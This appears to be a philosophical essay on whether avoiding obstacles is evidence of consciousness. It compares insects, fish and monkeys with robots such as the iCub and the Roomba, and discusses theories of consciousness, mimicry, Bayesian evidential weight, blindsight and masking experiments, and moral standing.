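Bennett and colleagues argue that a first-order self must come with experience because organisms never process information neutrally. Organisms learn to classify things by what helps or harms them, so every category attracts or repels them. This attraction and repulsion gives a state its quality. The first-order self is part of everything the organism does, and it also has a quality, which they identify with what it is like to be the organism.

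The argument's weak point is the word "quality", which has two senses. A state can have a quality in the sense that it makes the organism approach or withdraw, or in the sense that it feels like something. Natural selection can explain why organisms have states that make them approach or withdraw, but the argument needs a reason to think that these states also feel like something. The paper is also inconsistent about where feeling begins. It states that all living systems experience the world in some basic way, but also that there is nothing it is like to be a nematode.

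Telling self-caused change from other change may also be too simple an ability to be enough for experience. A singing cricket has to stop its own chirps from overwhelming its hearing. In 2006 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig traced much of the solution to a single neuron on each side of the cricket's body, which fires in time with the chirps and dampens the hearing system's response. If making this distinction were enough for experience, two neurons could produce experience. Bennett and colleagues can reply that a first-order self has to link all of an organism's actions, not just its songs. But in that case, evidence of reafference in a single sense, such as hearing, is not evidence of a first-order self.

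### From function to experience

Klein and Barron acknowledge that they assume, without proving it, that activity in certain brain structures is sufficient for consciousness. They then try to describe what those structures do. They compare this approach to that of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some traits tend to be inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carried heredity.

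Scientists often make progress in this way, so the assumption is not a flaw in itself. But Morgan could breed flies and count how many offspring inherited each combination of traits, whereas nobody can count experiences in bees. Klein and Barron's independent evidence comes from people, whose reports help connect brain activity with experience. That evidence is only as strong as the disputed case that the midbrain supports experience.

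Klein and Barron also point to similarities between the interface and experience. People experience the world from a point of view, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that consistently correcting for one's own movement is enough to define a space with oneself at its origin. But a phone that steadies its video also measures its own movement and compensates for it, and everything in the picture appears from the position of the lens. Few people would conclude that the phone has experiences. Klein and Barron could answer that it has no needs and no competing actions to choose between. That is reasonable, but it makes correcting for movement only part of what experience requires, and someone who doubts that the correction produces experience may also doubt that adding needs and choices would.

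In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) are sympathetic to the possibility that insects are conscious, but write that there can still be no formal certainty about it. Even in humans, researchers do not agree on which combination of abilities and brain functions produces experience.

Klein and Barron's theory is also hard to apply in practice. They call the process that makes an animal conscious π, and describe it as "as yet unknown". They add that a system could do the same job in a different way and not qualify. So researchers cannot tell whether an animal has π by watching it steer or by showing that it corrects for its own movement. They would have to compare its nervous system with those of animals that supposedly have π, without a precise description of what to look for. A bee and a nematode differ enough that a judgement is tempting, but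 a box jellyfish that learns to avoid mangrove roots is harder to classify.

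## Is a robot that avoids obstacles conscious?

If avoiding obstacles more often than chance is enough for basic consciousness, some robots already have it. Grey Walter's tortoises would not qualify, because they hit obstacles before responding to them, and a sceptic could dismiss Braitenberg's vehicles because they have no information about their own bodies. A more recent humanoid robot is harder to dismiss, because it detects people approaching, works out which part of its body they might touch, and moves that part away.

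### A humanoid that keeps its distance

*HARMONIOUS* (Rozlivek, Roncone and colleagues, 2024) describes a control program for the iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. The program moves 17 joints in the arms and torso to bring the hands to their targets without hitting anyone nearby. A camera above the robot's eyes measures depth and picks out points on a person's body. Sensors on the backs of the hands detect nearby things, and about 2,000 pressure sensors in an artificial skin detect touch.

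The program converts all these signals into the same form. For each obstacle, it works out which point on the robot is at risk, which direction the obstacle is in, and a threat level, which rises as the obstacle gets closer or presses harder. It then limits how fast that point may move towards the obstacle:

maximum approach speed = (0.3 − weighted threat) × *k*

Here *k* is 0.53 for the hand, 0.33 for the forearm, and 0.06 for the upper arm and torso, which cannot get out of the way as quickly. If the result is negative, that part of the body must back away.

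The robot also treats its own body as an obstacle. When a hand comes near the torso, the weighted threat is 1.2 − 20 × the distance in metres. At 5 cm the threat is 0.2, so the hand may approach at up to (0.3 − 0.2) × 0.53 = 0.053 metres per second. At 2 cm the threat is 0.8 and the limit is −0.265, so the hand must retreat at 0.265 metres per second or faster.

The program then looks for the gentlest joint movements that take the hands towards their targets within these limits. If no such movements exist, it allows the hands to deviate from their path. When someone touched the real robot's upper arm, the robot could move the arm aside and keep its hand near the target. Sometimes it reached around an obstacle, although the program contains no instructions for doing so.

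In one simulated test, an obstacle moved towards the robot as it reached for targets. The robot easily avoided the obstacle and reached the targets. With a rival program, it exceeded the time limit in half the trials and sometimes collided. The real iCub played a board game against a person who cheated by pushing it away and putting his hands in its path. Rozlivek and colleagues report that it coped without endangering him, but not how often it touched him. They also don't compare it with a robot moving blindly, so how far above chance it performed is unknown. Still, an arm that ignored approaching obstacles would presumably have hit many more of them.

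The responses to the camera and the hand sensors count as obstacle avoidance, but the response to touch comes too late. Rozlivek and colleagues write that the robot has "whole-body visuo-tactile awareness". This is fair in the functional sense, because the iCub has separate information about where people are and where its own arms are, and it uses both to steer. It satisfies step 2 of the argument better than a cockroach turning away from a touch on one antenna. By step 4, there should be something it is like for the iCub when a hand comes towards it.

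### Three ways to respond

We could accept that the iCub has first-order consciousness. Anyone who doubts this would have to deny that avoiding obstacles is sufficient for it, or add a condition that animals meet and robots do not.

Few people would conclude that a robot is conscious just because it avoids obstacles, but some researchers are open to conscious machines for other reasons. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives several examples. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious, though Schwitzgebel notes that they may not have meant phenomenal consciousness. In a 2025 interview the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems were already conscious. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years.

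Accepting the conclusion for humanoids means accepting it for much simpler robots. The toy cars Tom and Jerry avoided obstacles with 256 logic gates, so they would be conscious too, as would any robot vacuum cleaner that turns before it touches a chair. This may be easier to accept if the experience is very faint and never pleasant or painful, so that unplugging a vacuum cleaner does it no harm. But then learning that a bee is conscious in this sense would tell us much less about bees than most people want to know.

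Rodney Brooks, who built Allen and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in an essay from around 2017, *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, that he is "pretty sure" no robot built so far has even a rudimentary form of consciousness. One of his reasons is that hardly anyone is trying to build a conscious robot and nobody knows how. This reason is weak, because consciousness evolved in animals without anyone trying to produce it. Brooks thinks consciousness emerges from the way an animal's body and nervous system are put together. If so, it could also emerge in a robot without anyone intending it.

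Brooks has a better case when he describes what the machines contain. He uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Merkwelt* for the part of the world a creature can sense. Biologists must work out an animal's Merkwelt by experiment, whereas engineers can trace every signal through a robot's wiring and code. The early Roombas could detect a bump, a drop in the floor, certain infrared beams, a low battery and a full dirt bin. They found chair legs by hitting them, much as the tortoises did. Nothing inside connected picking up dirt with having a full bin, and if one drive wheel failed, the robot carried on in circles. Later Roombas used a camera to build a map. Brooks thinks someone could conceivably give such a robot a very tenuous kind of subjective experience, but says that nobody has.

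This tells us what information a Roomba has, but not whether having it feels like anything, a question Brooks mostly sets aside. He also compares Roombas to insects, which he thinks have no subjective experience, so his comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks bees do.

We can reject avoidance as sufficient evidence of consciousness without being certain that robots feel nothing. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that we should remain agnostic even about an AI system that had every marker of consciousness its supporters have proposed. An agnostic can't use the iCub as a counterexample, because that would mean claiming that it lacks experience, but can still say that its avoidance gives us too little reason to believe it has any. By the same standard, a bee's avoidance alone is also too little reason, but that seems acceptable because there are other kinds of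 evidence about bees.

### What theories of consciousness imply

The theories that researchers use to explain human consciousness mostly agree that avoiding obstacles is not enough, but for different reasons.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | A robot that only avoids obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| First-order representationalism (Tye's version) | Its content is available to beliefs and desires | Not conscious: its readings guide movement, and it has no beliefs or desires for them to affect |
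| Higher-order theory | The creature represents itself as being in that state | Not conscious: it represents obstacles but not its own perceptions |
| Global workspace theory | Many different processes can use the information | Not conscious: only the steering uses it |
| Recurrent processing theory | Signals loop back within the sensory system, binding features into one percept | Not conscious if signals run only from sensor to motor; unclear if they loop |
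| Integrated information theory | The system's parts affect one another so that the whole does more than the parts separately | Depends on the hardware: one-way wiring gives no consciousness, while loops may give a little |
| Sensorimotor theory | The creature knows how its movements change what it senses, and uses this in thought and planning | Not conscious: steering alone involves no thought or planning |

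Integrated information theory poses a particular problem for the claim that obstacle avoidance is evidence of basic consciousness. Engineers could build two robots that steer identically, one with one-way wiring and one with loops. Under the theory, the robot with loops could be slightly conscious and the other not conscious at all, so observers could not use collision records to determine which one was conscious.

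Engineers could meet some of the other requirements fairly easily, at least if we read them literally. Schwitzgebel describes global workspace theory as probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, and Dehaene as its leading advocate. The iCub's obstacle readings go to the program that moves its joints. During the board game, a separate program chose the cards. Connecting the readings to the card-choosing program, a memory and a speech system would make them much more widely available, but few people would expect this to make the robot conscious.

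Higher-order theory has the same difficulty. In Lau's version, a perception becomes conscious when a mechanism judges that it reflects the world rather than noise. The iCub ignores light pressure on its skin and groups stronger touches together to filter out false alarms, which is a crude judgement of that sort. Lau also requires the perception to affect a system that can reason about causes, which the iCub lacks. Whether the robot counts as conscious therefore depends heavily on the details of a theory, which its supporters worked out mainly by studying people.

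### Knowing how movement changes what one senses

The sensorimotor theory comes closest to treating steering as a basis for experience. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë set it out in 2001, using the example of a missile following an aeroplane. If the missile speeds up, the plane's image in its camera grows, and if the missile turns, the image shifts. A guidance system that tracks these regularities has what they call mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking planes. They do not conclude that the missile is aware of the plane, because awareness would also require it to use this mastery in thinking and planning.

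*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) requires more for mastery itself than senses and movements that continually affect each other. The system must have learned how they are related, so that it anticipates the effects of its actions and is surprised when they turn out differently.

The iCub meets only part of this standard. Its program can calculate how turning any joint will move any point on its body, but engineers supplied the geometry it uses. In an earlier project, Roncone and colleagues had an iCub learn to connect the sight of an approaching object with the touch that followed. The newer program uses preset zones around the skin. So the earlier robot came closer to mastery, although the newer one may well be better at avoiding people.

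In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues included a similar idea in a list of features that might indicate consciousness in AI. As *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* reports it, a system has the embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses that model in perception or control. If the iCub moves its arm away from someone's hand, for example, the pressure reading disappears although the hand is still there. A robot that modelled this effect could work out that the hand had not moved. The iCub's program may look as if it does this, but it only keeps the old reading for a set time while its threat fades, so that the arm does not swing straight back. The robot arms described earlier, which learned their own shape from cameras, have a better claim to the indicator.

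*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a creature's body shapes what it perceives, and criticizes many robots for keeping perception, planning and control in separate modules. The iCub also has separate modules, but it describes a person only in terms of which part of its own body is at risk, so its body does affect how it represents what is nearby. In this respect, the iCub differs less from an animal than the criticism implies.

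### Conditions that robots might not meet

A defender of the argument for animals could say that avoidance is evidence of consciousness only in living things. Meertens and colleagues mention two views of this kind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness may be unique to living systems, and Ned Block has suggested that it may depend on some biological condition below the level of computation. Others emphasise autopoiesis, the process by which an organism continually produces and repairs its own parts. An organism has to keep itself going, so a collision can be bad for it regardless of anyone else's purposes, whereas a dent in the iCub matters mainly to the people who have to fix it.

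This difference is real, but connecting it with experience needs a further argument. A slime mould maintains itself and can find its way out of a trap, and a plant root grows round a stone, yet most people doubt that either feels anything, so being alive and steering successfully would not be enough. A robot might also meet the condition one day by making its own parts and patching its own skin. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that genuine autopoiesis might require something like an artificial organism. If that is right, the condition rules out the iCub but not every possible robot.

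A second proposal is that obstacles must matter to the creature by being good or bad for it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) assesses AI systems against a long list of features, including whether positively or negatively weighted representations come between perception and goal-directed decisions. The iCub's threat level seems to qualify, because it comes between the sensors and the joints, and a higher level makes the robot keep further away. Rozlivek and colleagues also cite a robot whose designers, Kuehn and Haddadin, go further and describe its reflexes in terms of pain.

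To exclude the iCub, we could require the good or bad value to have wider effects, for example on what the creature learns and which goals it chooses. This is better than requiring the threat to *feel* bad, because then we would need to know whether a creature has feelings before we could use its avoidance as evidence that it does. The iCub fails the wider-effects test, because being pushed by a player does not make it avoid him more in the next round. But engineers already build robots that learn from rewards and penalties, so some robots would pass, as a rat would.

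Kinship is the most intuitive of the added conditions. We know that people are conscious, and other animals are related to us. Brooks argues that if humans are conscious, Neanderthals probably were too, since the two interbred, and that it is then hard to deny consciousness to the great apes. Each step is persuasive because the animals it compares are so similar.

The same reasoning is much weaker for bees. The last ancestor we share with octopuses and insects lived about 600 million years ago, and Brooks describes it as a flatworm a few millimetres long with perhaps a couple of thousand neurons. If that worm had no experiences, bees would have had to evolve consciousness separately from us, and kinship gives little reason to think that they did.

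Kinship with us may be a good reason to expect consciousness in a cat, but consciousness could also exist without it. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, imagine aliens who are unrelated to us but fly spacecraft, communicate and cooperate as well as we do. They think we should presume that such aliens are conscious, because otherwise we would be suspiciously lucky to be among the few sophisticated creatures in the universe with experiences.

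All three proposals risk making avoidance irrelevant. If we believe a cat is conscious because it is a mammal, we have the same reason to believe it when the cat is asleep on a sofa as when it steps over a block. The original argument survives only if avoidance still counts as evidence after the new condition is added. Merker's theory of the midbrain might meet this requirement because it links experience to the way an animal controls its movements, but it depends on evidence from the brain that we cannot get by watching the animal.

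### Was the robot designed to seem conscious?

When a robot bumps into someone and says "Sorry, I didn't see you there," the apology is not good evidence that the robot feels regret. Schwitzgebel and Pober explain why with an account of mimicry. Viceroy butterflies have a pattern like that of monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and predators that avoid monarchs tend to avoid viceroys too. Viceroys have the pattern because of this effect on predators, so a biologist who knows this cannot infer from the pattern that a viceroy is toxic.

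Mimicry generally involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has a visible feature that normally indicates something else, as the monarch butterfly's pattern indicates poison. The mimic has a similar feature because of how the receiver reacts to the resemblance. Someone who copies another person's route across stepping stones to keep their feet dry is not a mimic in this sense, because the route works whether or not anyone is watching.

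Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. When a person says it, the word normally indicates an intention to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers knew how a child would hear it, so we cannot infer that the toy intends anything. They argue that simple language models are mimics too, because the models produce text patterned on human writing for people who will read it as meaningful. They conclude that a mimic might still be conscious, just as a viceroy butterfly might turn out to be toxic, but that its resemblance to a conscious being is not a good reason to think so.

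Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument does not apply to a vacuum cleaner that turns before it reaches a chair. Its designers wanted it to miss the chair, and it would be just as useful with nobody home. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that systems become less like pure mimics as engineers train them to pursue goals successfully. A robot also can't fake avoidance the way it might fake regret, because it either hits the chair or doesn't. Its avoidance therefore remains good evidence of functional awareness.

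The mimicry argument applies to only some of the iCub's behavior. Rozlivek and colleagues gave its hands the smooth acceleration and slowing typical of human reaching, partly to make the robot natural to interact with. If a player feels that the robot is being careful because it moves like a careful person, the argument gives him reason to distrust that impression, but not to doubt that the robot detected his hand.

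But escaping the mimicry argument does not make avoidance good evidence of experience. Schwitzgebel and Pober presume that aliens are conscious on the basis of complex goals, communication and cooperation, and a vacuum cleaner shows none of these. They say that the standard could be lower, but only as low as the simplest animals we already have reason to consider conscious, so the disagreement about bees matters here too.

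Design also weakens the evidence even without mimicry. Rozlivek and colleagues adjusted the settings that keep the iCub's arms apart until the robot reacted appropriately, first in simulation and then on the real machine. They would have done this whether or not the robot felt anything, so its appropriate reactions are about equally likely either way. Natural selection had a similar effect on bees, since bees that kept crashing would have left fewer descendants. The fact that bees evolved and robots were engineered is therefore not enough to make a bee's avoidance better evidence than a robot's. We also need some reason to think that bees' steering evolved to depend on conscious experience.

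### Comparing robots without settling the question

Engineers can also compare robots by their functional awareness alone, as Meertens and colleagues propose. Aviation has a similar idea, "situation awareness", which means noticing the relevant features of a situation, understanding why they matter and anticipating what might change. A flight crew can share this awareness without anyone supposing that the crew has a collective experience.

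Meertens and colleagues want the assessment to suit the system's task, cover several separate abilities, and work for a swarm as well as a single machine. It should also predict the system's performance, while describing abilities general enough to compare across machines. The iCub would do well at relating people to the whole surface of its body but poorly at remembering them, because its record of an obstacle soon fades. A Roomba with a map might have few ways to detect a person but keep a lasting record of the room, so neither robot would simply be more aware than the other.

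This is a sensible way to compare robots, but the word "awareness" could mislead people. Meertens and colleagues prefer it to Block's "access consciousness" partly because the public and lawmakers can understand it. But they also cite evidence that the more people use a language model, the more inclined they are to attribute experience to it. Someone who hears that the iCub is aware of a player's hand could easily conclude that it feels the hand coming.

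## Which behavioural tests would be stronger evidence?

The iCub robot moves its arm away from an approaching hand, as a child would. A stronger test would be one that conscious creatures often pass and creatures without conscious experience rarely pass.

### How far should a result move us?

We can express the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

evidential weight = probability of the behaviour if the creature is conscious ÷ probability of the behaviour if it is not

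As with Huxley's frog, we multiply the odds by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose we start by giving an unfamiliar animal a 20% chance of being conscious, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Suppose also that it would avoid obstacles more often than chance with probability 0.98 if it were conscious and 0.90 if it were not. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. If the animal avoids the obstacles, the odds rise to about 0.27, a probability of about 21%.

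Now suppose a conscious animal would pass a harder test with probability 0.6, and an animal without experience would pass with probability 0.1. The ratio is 6, so a pass raises the odds that the animal is conscious to 1.5, and the probability to 60%. A conscious animal is much more likely to fail this test than to bump into obstacles, but passing it is still far better evidence than avoiding obstacles, because an animal without experience would seldom pass.

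These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Disagreements about bees are mostly about the bottom number, which is how well a bee would perform if it felt nothing.

With the same numbers, failing to avoid obstacles would change the estimate more than succeeding does. The probability of failure is 0.02 for a conscious animal and 0.10 for one without experience, so failure would divide the odds of consciousness by five, from 0.25 to 0.05. The probability would fall from 20% to about 5%, a drop of about 15 percentage points. Success raised it by only about one point because we expected the animal to succeed whether or not it was conscious.

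This works only if the animal could have avoided the obstacles. A paralysed animal will fail whether or not it is conscious, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, give the example of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little more than their eyes. A missing sense also blocks the inference. A bat with tightly plugged ears will hit wires in the dark whether or not it is conscious.

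### What people can do unconsciously

One way to estimate how likely a behaviour is without consciousness is to find out what people can do unconsciously. The research group Rethink Priorities chose 53 features that might indicate that an invertebrate has good or bad feelings. Waldhorn (2019), in *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?*, checked which of them can occur unconsciously in humans. By her rule, those that can may not be evidence of consciousness by themselves. For example, a comatose patient's leg can pull away when pinched, so pulling away is a poor sign of pain. Even learning to avoid something harmful can happen without a brain. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* cites an experiment that found such learning in rats' spinal cords after researchers had disconnected them from the brain.

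Obstacle avoidance is weak evidence by this rule, even without the findings on blindsight. Sleepwalkers can find their way around familiar places and use tools. Waldhorn mentions a man who drove his car during an episode, took out a tyre iron and beat his mother-in-law with it. If sleepwalkers are unconscious, people can navigate unconsciously. But parts of a sleepwalker's brain are awake, and someone who remembers nothing afterwards may still have experienced something during the episode.

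Waldhorn qualifies her rule by noting that a function that can occur unconsciously may still be conscious most of the time. She quotes the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who compares findings of unconscious cases to showing that a thief can start a car without a key, which does not prove that keys are useless. A single unconscious case shows only that the ratio's denominator is above zero. If a behaviour had a probability of 0.95 with consciousness and 0.05 without it, the ratio would be 19, which would make the behaviour strong evidence despite the exceptions.

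One unconscious form of a function also does not show that every form can be unconscious. People apply grammar without thinking about it, but that does not mean they could compose a philosophy lecture in the same way. Similarly, the fact that a person's hand can swing round an unseen obstacle is only weak evidence that someone could unconsciously plan a detour through an unfamiliar building.

### Monkeys that reported a blank

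An experimenter can learn more by testing an animal in two ways with the same stimulus. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig did this in 1995 with macaques whose primary visual cortex was damaged. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, explain that the monkeys had to indicate where a stimulus was in one task, and whether there was a stimulus or only a blank screen in the other. The monkeys located stimuli in the affected part of their visual field more often than expected by chance, yet they classed the same kind of stimulus as a blank. People with blindsight show a similar pattern. In 2015 Masatoshi Yoshida and Tadashi Isa found the same pattern in monkeys again, using more rigorous methods.

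The locating task alone would have suggested that the monkeys could see the stimuli, and most obstacle-avoidance experiments have no equivalent of the second task. But a sceptic can say that choosing "blank" is just another trained movement, and that unconscious information could guide it as easily as it guides pointing. Crump and Birch think the experiment is better evidence about which part of the brain monkeys' conscious vision depends on, if they have any, than about whether they have any.

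Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, warn that repeated answers in behavioural tests can become habits, as when someone keeps saying "yes, I'm listening" without listening. A monkey may also press "not seen" after seeing the stimulus if that answer brings a larger reward. Experimenters can reduce these problems by rewarding both answers equally and checking whether the response has become a habit.

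In a 2020 experiment, Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained two crows to report a grey square that sometimes flashed on a screen. After 2.5 seconds a red or blue square appeared, and its colour determined whether the crow should move or keep still to report the grey one. The crow could not prepare the right movement in advance, which made its answer less like a fixed movement. However, the two birds needed about 26,000 and 41,000 training trials. Crump and Birch think it would be much more convincing if the crows reported the square in a new way, without training.

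### Cues with opposite effects

Suppose a psychologist shows you the word "spice" and asks you to complete "spi..." with a different word. If you saw "spice" clearly, you will probably avoid it and write something like "spike". If it flashed by too quickly for you to notice, you become more likely to write "spice" than if you hadn't been shown it at all.

Moran Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) found a way to do this without language, and tested four rhesus macaques and 145 people. Each had to find a target on one side of a screen. Just beforehand, a cue appeared on the opposite side for 250 milliseconds, or for only 17 or 33. After the long cues, both species found the target faster than after cues that predicted nothing, so they had apparently learned to look at the other side. After the brief cues, they were slower than after equally brief cues that predicted nothing, presumably because the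 cue drew their attention to the wrong place. The people said they had not seen the brief cues.

A reversal is harder to explain away than a drop in performance, but Crump and Birch are still concerned about signal strength, a problem Rosenthal also raises. A weak signal could attract attention but be too weak to learn from.

Ben-Haim and colleagues tested this explanation in people. Partway through, they told some participants that there were brief cues. Many then began to see them and did nearly as well as with the long cues, although the brief cues had not changed. They told other participants the rule at the start, so they did not need to learn it, and the reversal still occurred. Nobody could give the macaques these instructions, so applying the result to them relies on the similarity between human and macaque brains. Crump and Birch find that argument persuasive for macaques, which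 most people already think are conscious, but not for bees or octopuses. Even rats do not reliably respond to hidden images as people do.

### Abilities that improve together

Birch's own proposal does not depend on any single task. His "facilitation hypothesis" is that perceiving something consciously makes a whole group of abilities easier, compared with perceiving the same thing unconsciously. He suggests three candidates based on experiments with people:

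- trace conditioning, such as learning that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye a second after the tone has ended
- rapid reversal learning, which means adjusting within about a hundred trials when a cue comes to predict the opposite of what it did before
- cross-modal learning, such as connecting a smell with a sound

The evidence for these is uneven. Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that people learned to connect the tone with the puff when a gap separated them only if they were aware of how the two were related. Droege and colleagues point out that the people in this experiment were watching a silent film, so distraction may explain why some failed to learn the connection. They also cite reports of trace conditioning in patients in a vegetative state. A 2018 study of cross-modal learning reported that people could connect sights with sounds when they perceived both unconsciously.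 Birch suspects that some of them consciously heard the sound, a spoken name, without recognising it as a name.

Birch proposes testing an animal such as a bee for all three abilities, then masking the stimuli, for instance by showing a second image immediately after each one. If the abilities depend on conscious perception, they should disappear together while simpler kinds of learning survive. A bee cannot report whether the mask prevented conscious perception. Birch replies that if one mask removed all three abilities and spared the simpler ones, this would support both the conclusion that the abilities involve consciousness and the conclusion that the mask had prevented it.

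Crump and Birch suggest gradually varying the duration of the stimulus. If performance suddenly improved at about 50 milliseconds, researchers could check whether other abilities appeared at the same point. Signal strength might explain a threshold in one task, but that explanation becomes less plausible as more tasks share the threshold. Someone who agrees with Rosenthal that being conscious adds little to a state's usefulness would reject the facilitation hypothesis from the start. The method also needs an animal that can learn many things, so it may never work for snails or earthworms.

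### An avoidance experiment on these lines

An experimenter could build obstacle avoidance into this kind of test. For example, a fish could swim towards a wall with two openings, one of which has a clear barrier behind it that the fish cannot detect in time to avoid. Just before the fish has to choose, a dark, expanding shape would appear beside the other opening. The test requires a fish that tends to swerve away from such shapes because they look like something approaching. A fish that follows this reflex will hit the barrier, while a fish that has learned that the shape always marks the clear opening will swim towards it and get through.

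The experimenter switches the sides at random, shows the shape for 10 to 250 milliseconds, and then masks it. Without a shape, the fish should get through half the time. Suppose it gets through on 80% of trials when the shape lasts 200 milliseconds and on 30% when it lasts 20. The brief shape must have registered somehow, because the score is below chance, but only the longer one allowed the fish to use the rule.

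People should first try a virtual version of the task and say after each trial whether they saw the shape. If their scores switch from below chance to above it at about the duration where they begin to report seeing it, the experimenter has some reason to look for the same switch in fish. The next step would be to test whether other abilities also appear at that duration, such as coping with a reversed rule or a one-second delay between the shape and the choice.

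| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The fish swerves away from the shape at every duration | It is using a reflex or cannot learn the rule, so the estimate hardly changes |
| Its score rises gradually as the shape lasts longer | A stronger signal could explain the improvement |
| Its score jumps at one duration, in this task only | The fish seems to process brief and long shapes differently, which is modest evidence |
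| Several abilities appear at the same duration, and the swerve survives below it | This is the strongest result, because signal strength would have to produce the same threshold in every task |

The experimenter would still be counting collisions, but the total would matter much less than how it changed with the duration of the shape.

### Combining several indicators

Pennartz and colleagues doubt that any one behaviour can be decisive, so they propose six indicators:

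- pursuing goals and learning from an internal model of the world
- having suitable brain anatomy and activity
- detecting things accurately and judging one's own perceptions
- remembering what happened, where and when
- being susceptible to illusions
- acting as though objects stay put while one moves

They look for consistency across the list, much as doctors add up several scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale. They judge that rodents and birds do well on all six items, although the evidence has gaps.

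The last indicator is the closest to obstacle avoidance. Pennartz and colleagues illustrate it with Humphrey's monkey Helen, who could cross a room full of obstacles with hardly any striate cortex. But she tried to pick up a piece of black tape stuck to the floor every time she saw it, as if she had never seen it before. She also could not reach for an object unless she had just looked straight at it. Pennartz and colleagues take this to suggest that she had no stable view of the scene, in which case even a monkey can avoid obstacles well without one.

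Combining indicators helps most when they are independent. In the invented example, one test with a ratio of 6 raised the probability from 20% to 60%, and an independent second test of the same strength would raise it to 90%. If the second test measured the same ability again, the probability would stay close to 60%. Reaching 60% with markers as weak as avoidance would take about 21 independent markers. The six indicators are not fully independent, because Pennartz and colleagues derive them all from the idea that consciousness gives a creature a survey of its body and surroundings through several senses at once. Anyone who doubts that idea has a reason to doubt several of the indicators.

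Pennartz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that agile robots that could cross rough ground and open doors did not yet show signs of consciousness. Engineers can program a robot to pursue a goal or to press a "not seen" key. Honda's humanoid Asimo could kick a football into a goal, but it repeated the same movements at the next show. A robot with fast processors might also check its surroundings one item at a time without ever forming an overall survey. Pennartz and colleagues therefore recommend watching robots for long periods in changing surroundings, where ready-made solutions would fail. They compare this to studying orcas that work together to make waves and wash seals off the ice. Robots have since become more adaptable, and some can learn their own shape, but the advice still makes sense.

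Droege and colleagues concentrate on flexibility, which they define as adapting both goals and actions to the situation. They built a zebrafish maze with three possible turns, all leading to routes of equal length. In a pilot study of 12 fish, 50% of choices were for the first turn, about 42% for the last and about 8% for the middle one. They then planned to replace the middle turn with a shortcut. A fish that gave up its usual turn to take the shortcut would show flexibility, especially if it had only seen the new layout from above before entering. They add that a fish that missed the shortcut might still be flexible.

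Taking a newly opened shortcut is a more demanding test than avoiding walls. But a fish might enter the new passage only because it is new, so the experiment also needs a new passage that saves no distance. And a robot with a map and a route planner would take the shortcut as soon as it appeared on the map. Droege and colleagues connect flexibility with consciousness through a theory that being conscious consists in representing the present moment. They think flexible action requires this representation. Someone who does not accept the theory could say that the robot's updated map represents the present moment too.

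### Do indicators found in people transfer?

Tests that rely on masking or blindsight all start from the difference between what people do consciously and what they do unconsciously. Browning and Veit (2020) object in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* that this may be the wrong difference. They call a process *unconscious* if it happens outside awareness in a creature that is otherwise conscious, and *nonconscious* if it happens in a creature that has no experiences. Experiments on people can only reveal unconscious processes, but we want to know whether a bee's processes are nonconscious.

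They compare this to studying corpses to find out what distinguishes living things from lifeless ones. Because corpses decompose and living bodies don't, we might take decomposition as the mark of lifelessness and conclude that rocks, which don't decompose either, are alive.

Waldhorn's rule could be wrong in either direction. People may need consciousness for a task, such as trace conditioning, that a differently built creature could do without it. Or people may be able to do something unconsciously only because they are conscious at other times. The absent-minded driver, for example, had to pay attention while learning to drive. If a creature had to be conscious to learn to drive, driving would be good evidence of consciousness, but the rule would exclude it.

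The objection applies to the ratio's denominator, which should be the probability that a nonconscious creature would show the behaviour. Human experiments instead estimate how often an unconscious process in a conscious person produces it. TN walked round the clutter in the corridor after a lifetime of moving through rooms he could see, so we cannot infer from his success how well a creature that had never experienced anything would do.

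Browning and Veit are more comfortable applying human indicators to animals than to machines because animals are related to us and have similar nervous systems. These reasons are weaker for bees than for cats and don't apply to machines. An engineer could program a robot to swerve away from brief shapes and follow a rule for longer ones, with the same threshold in every task. The robot would produce the strongest result in the table, but this wouldn't be evidence of consciousness because the engineer had designed it to produce that result. The same result would be good evidence of consciousness in a fish and somewhat weaker evidence in a bee. Crump and Birch acknowledge that even then, an animal with a very different brain might have two kinds of processing separated by a sharp threshold and experience neither.

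### Would bare awareness matter morally?

If the tests convinced us that a fish experiences the wall in front of it, we would still have to ask whether the fish has moral standing, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Many people think consciousness gives a creature moral standing, but the conscious creatures they have in mind can usually enjoy things and suffer. A creature might be aware of surfaces and its own body without anything ever feeling good or bad to it.

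A creature that experienced a wall as being on its left and felt nothing else would feel no pain on hitting the wall and no relief on missing it. On one view, it would therefore have no moral standing. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Droege and colleagues reason similarly when they write that taking apart a robot vacuum cleaner is not an ethical problem because the machine feels no pain.

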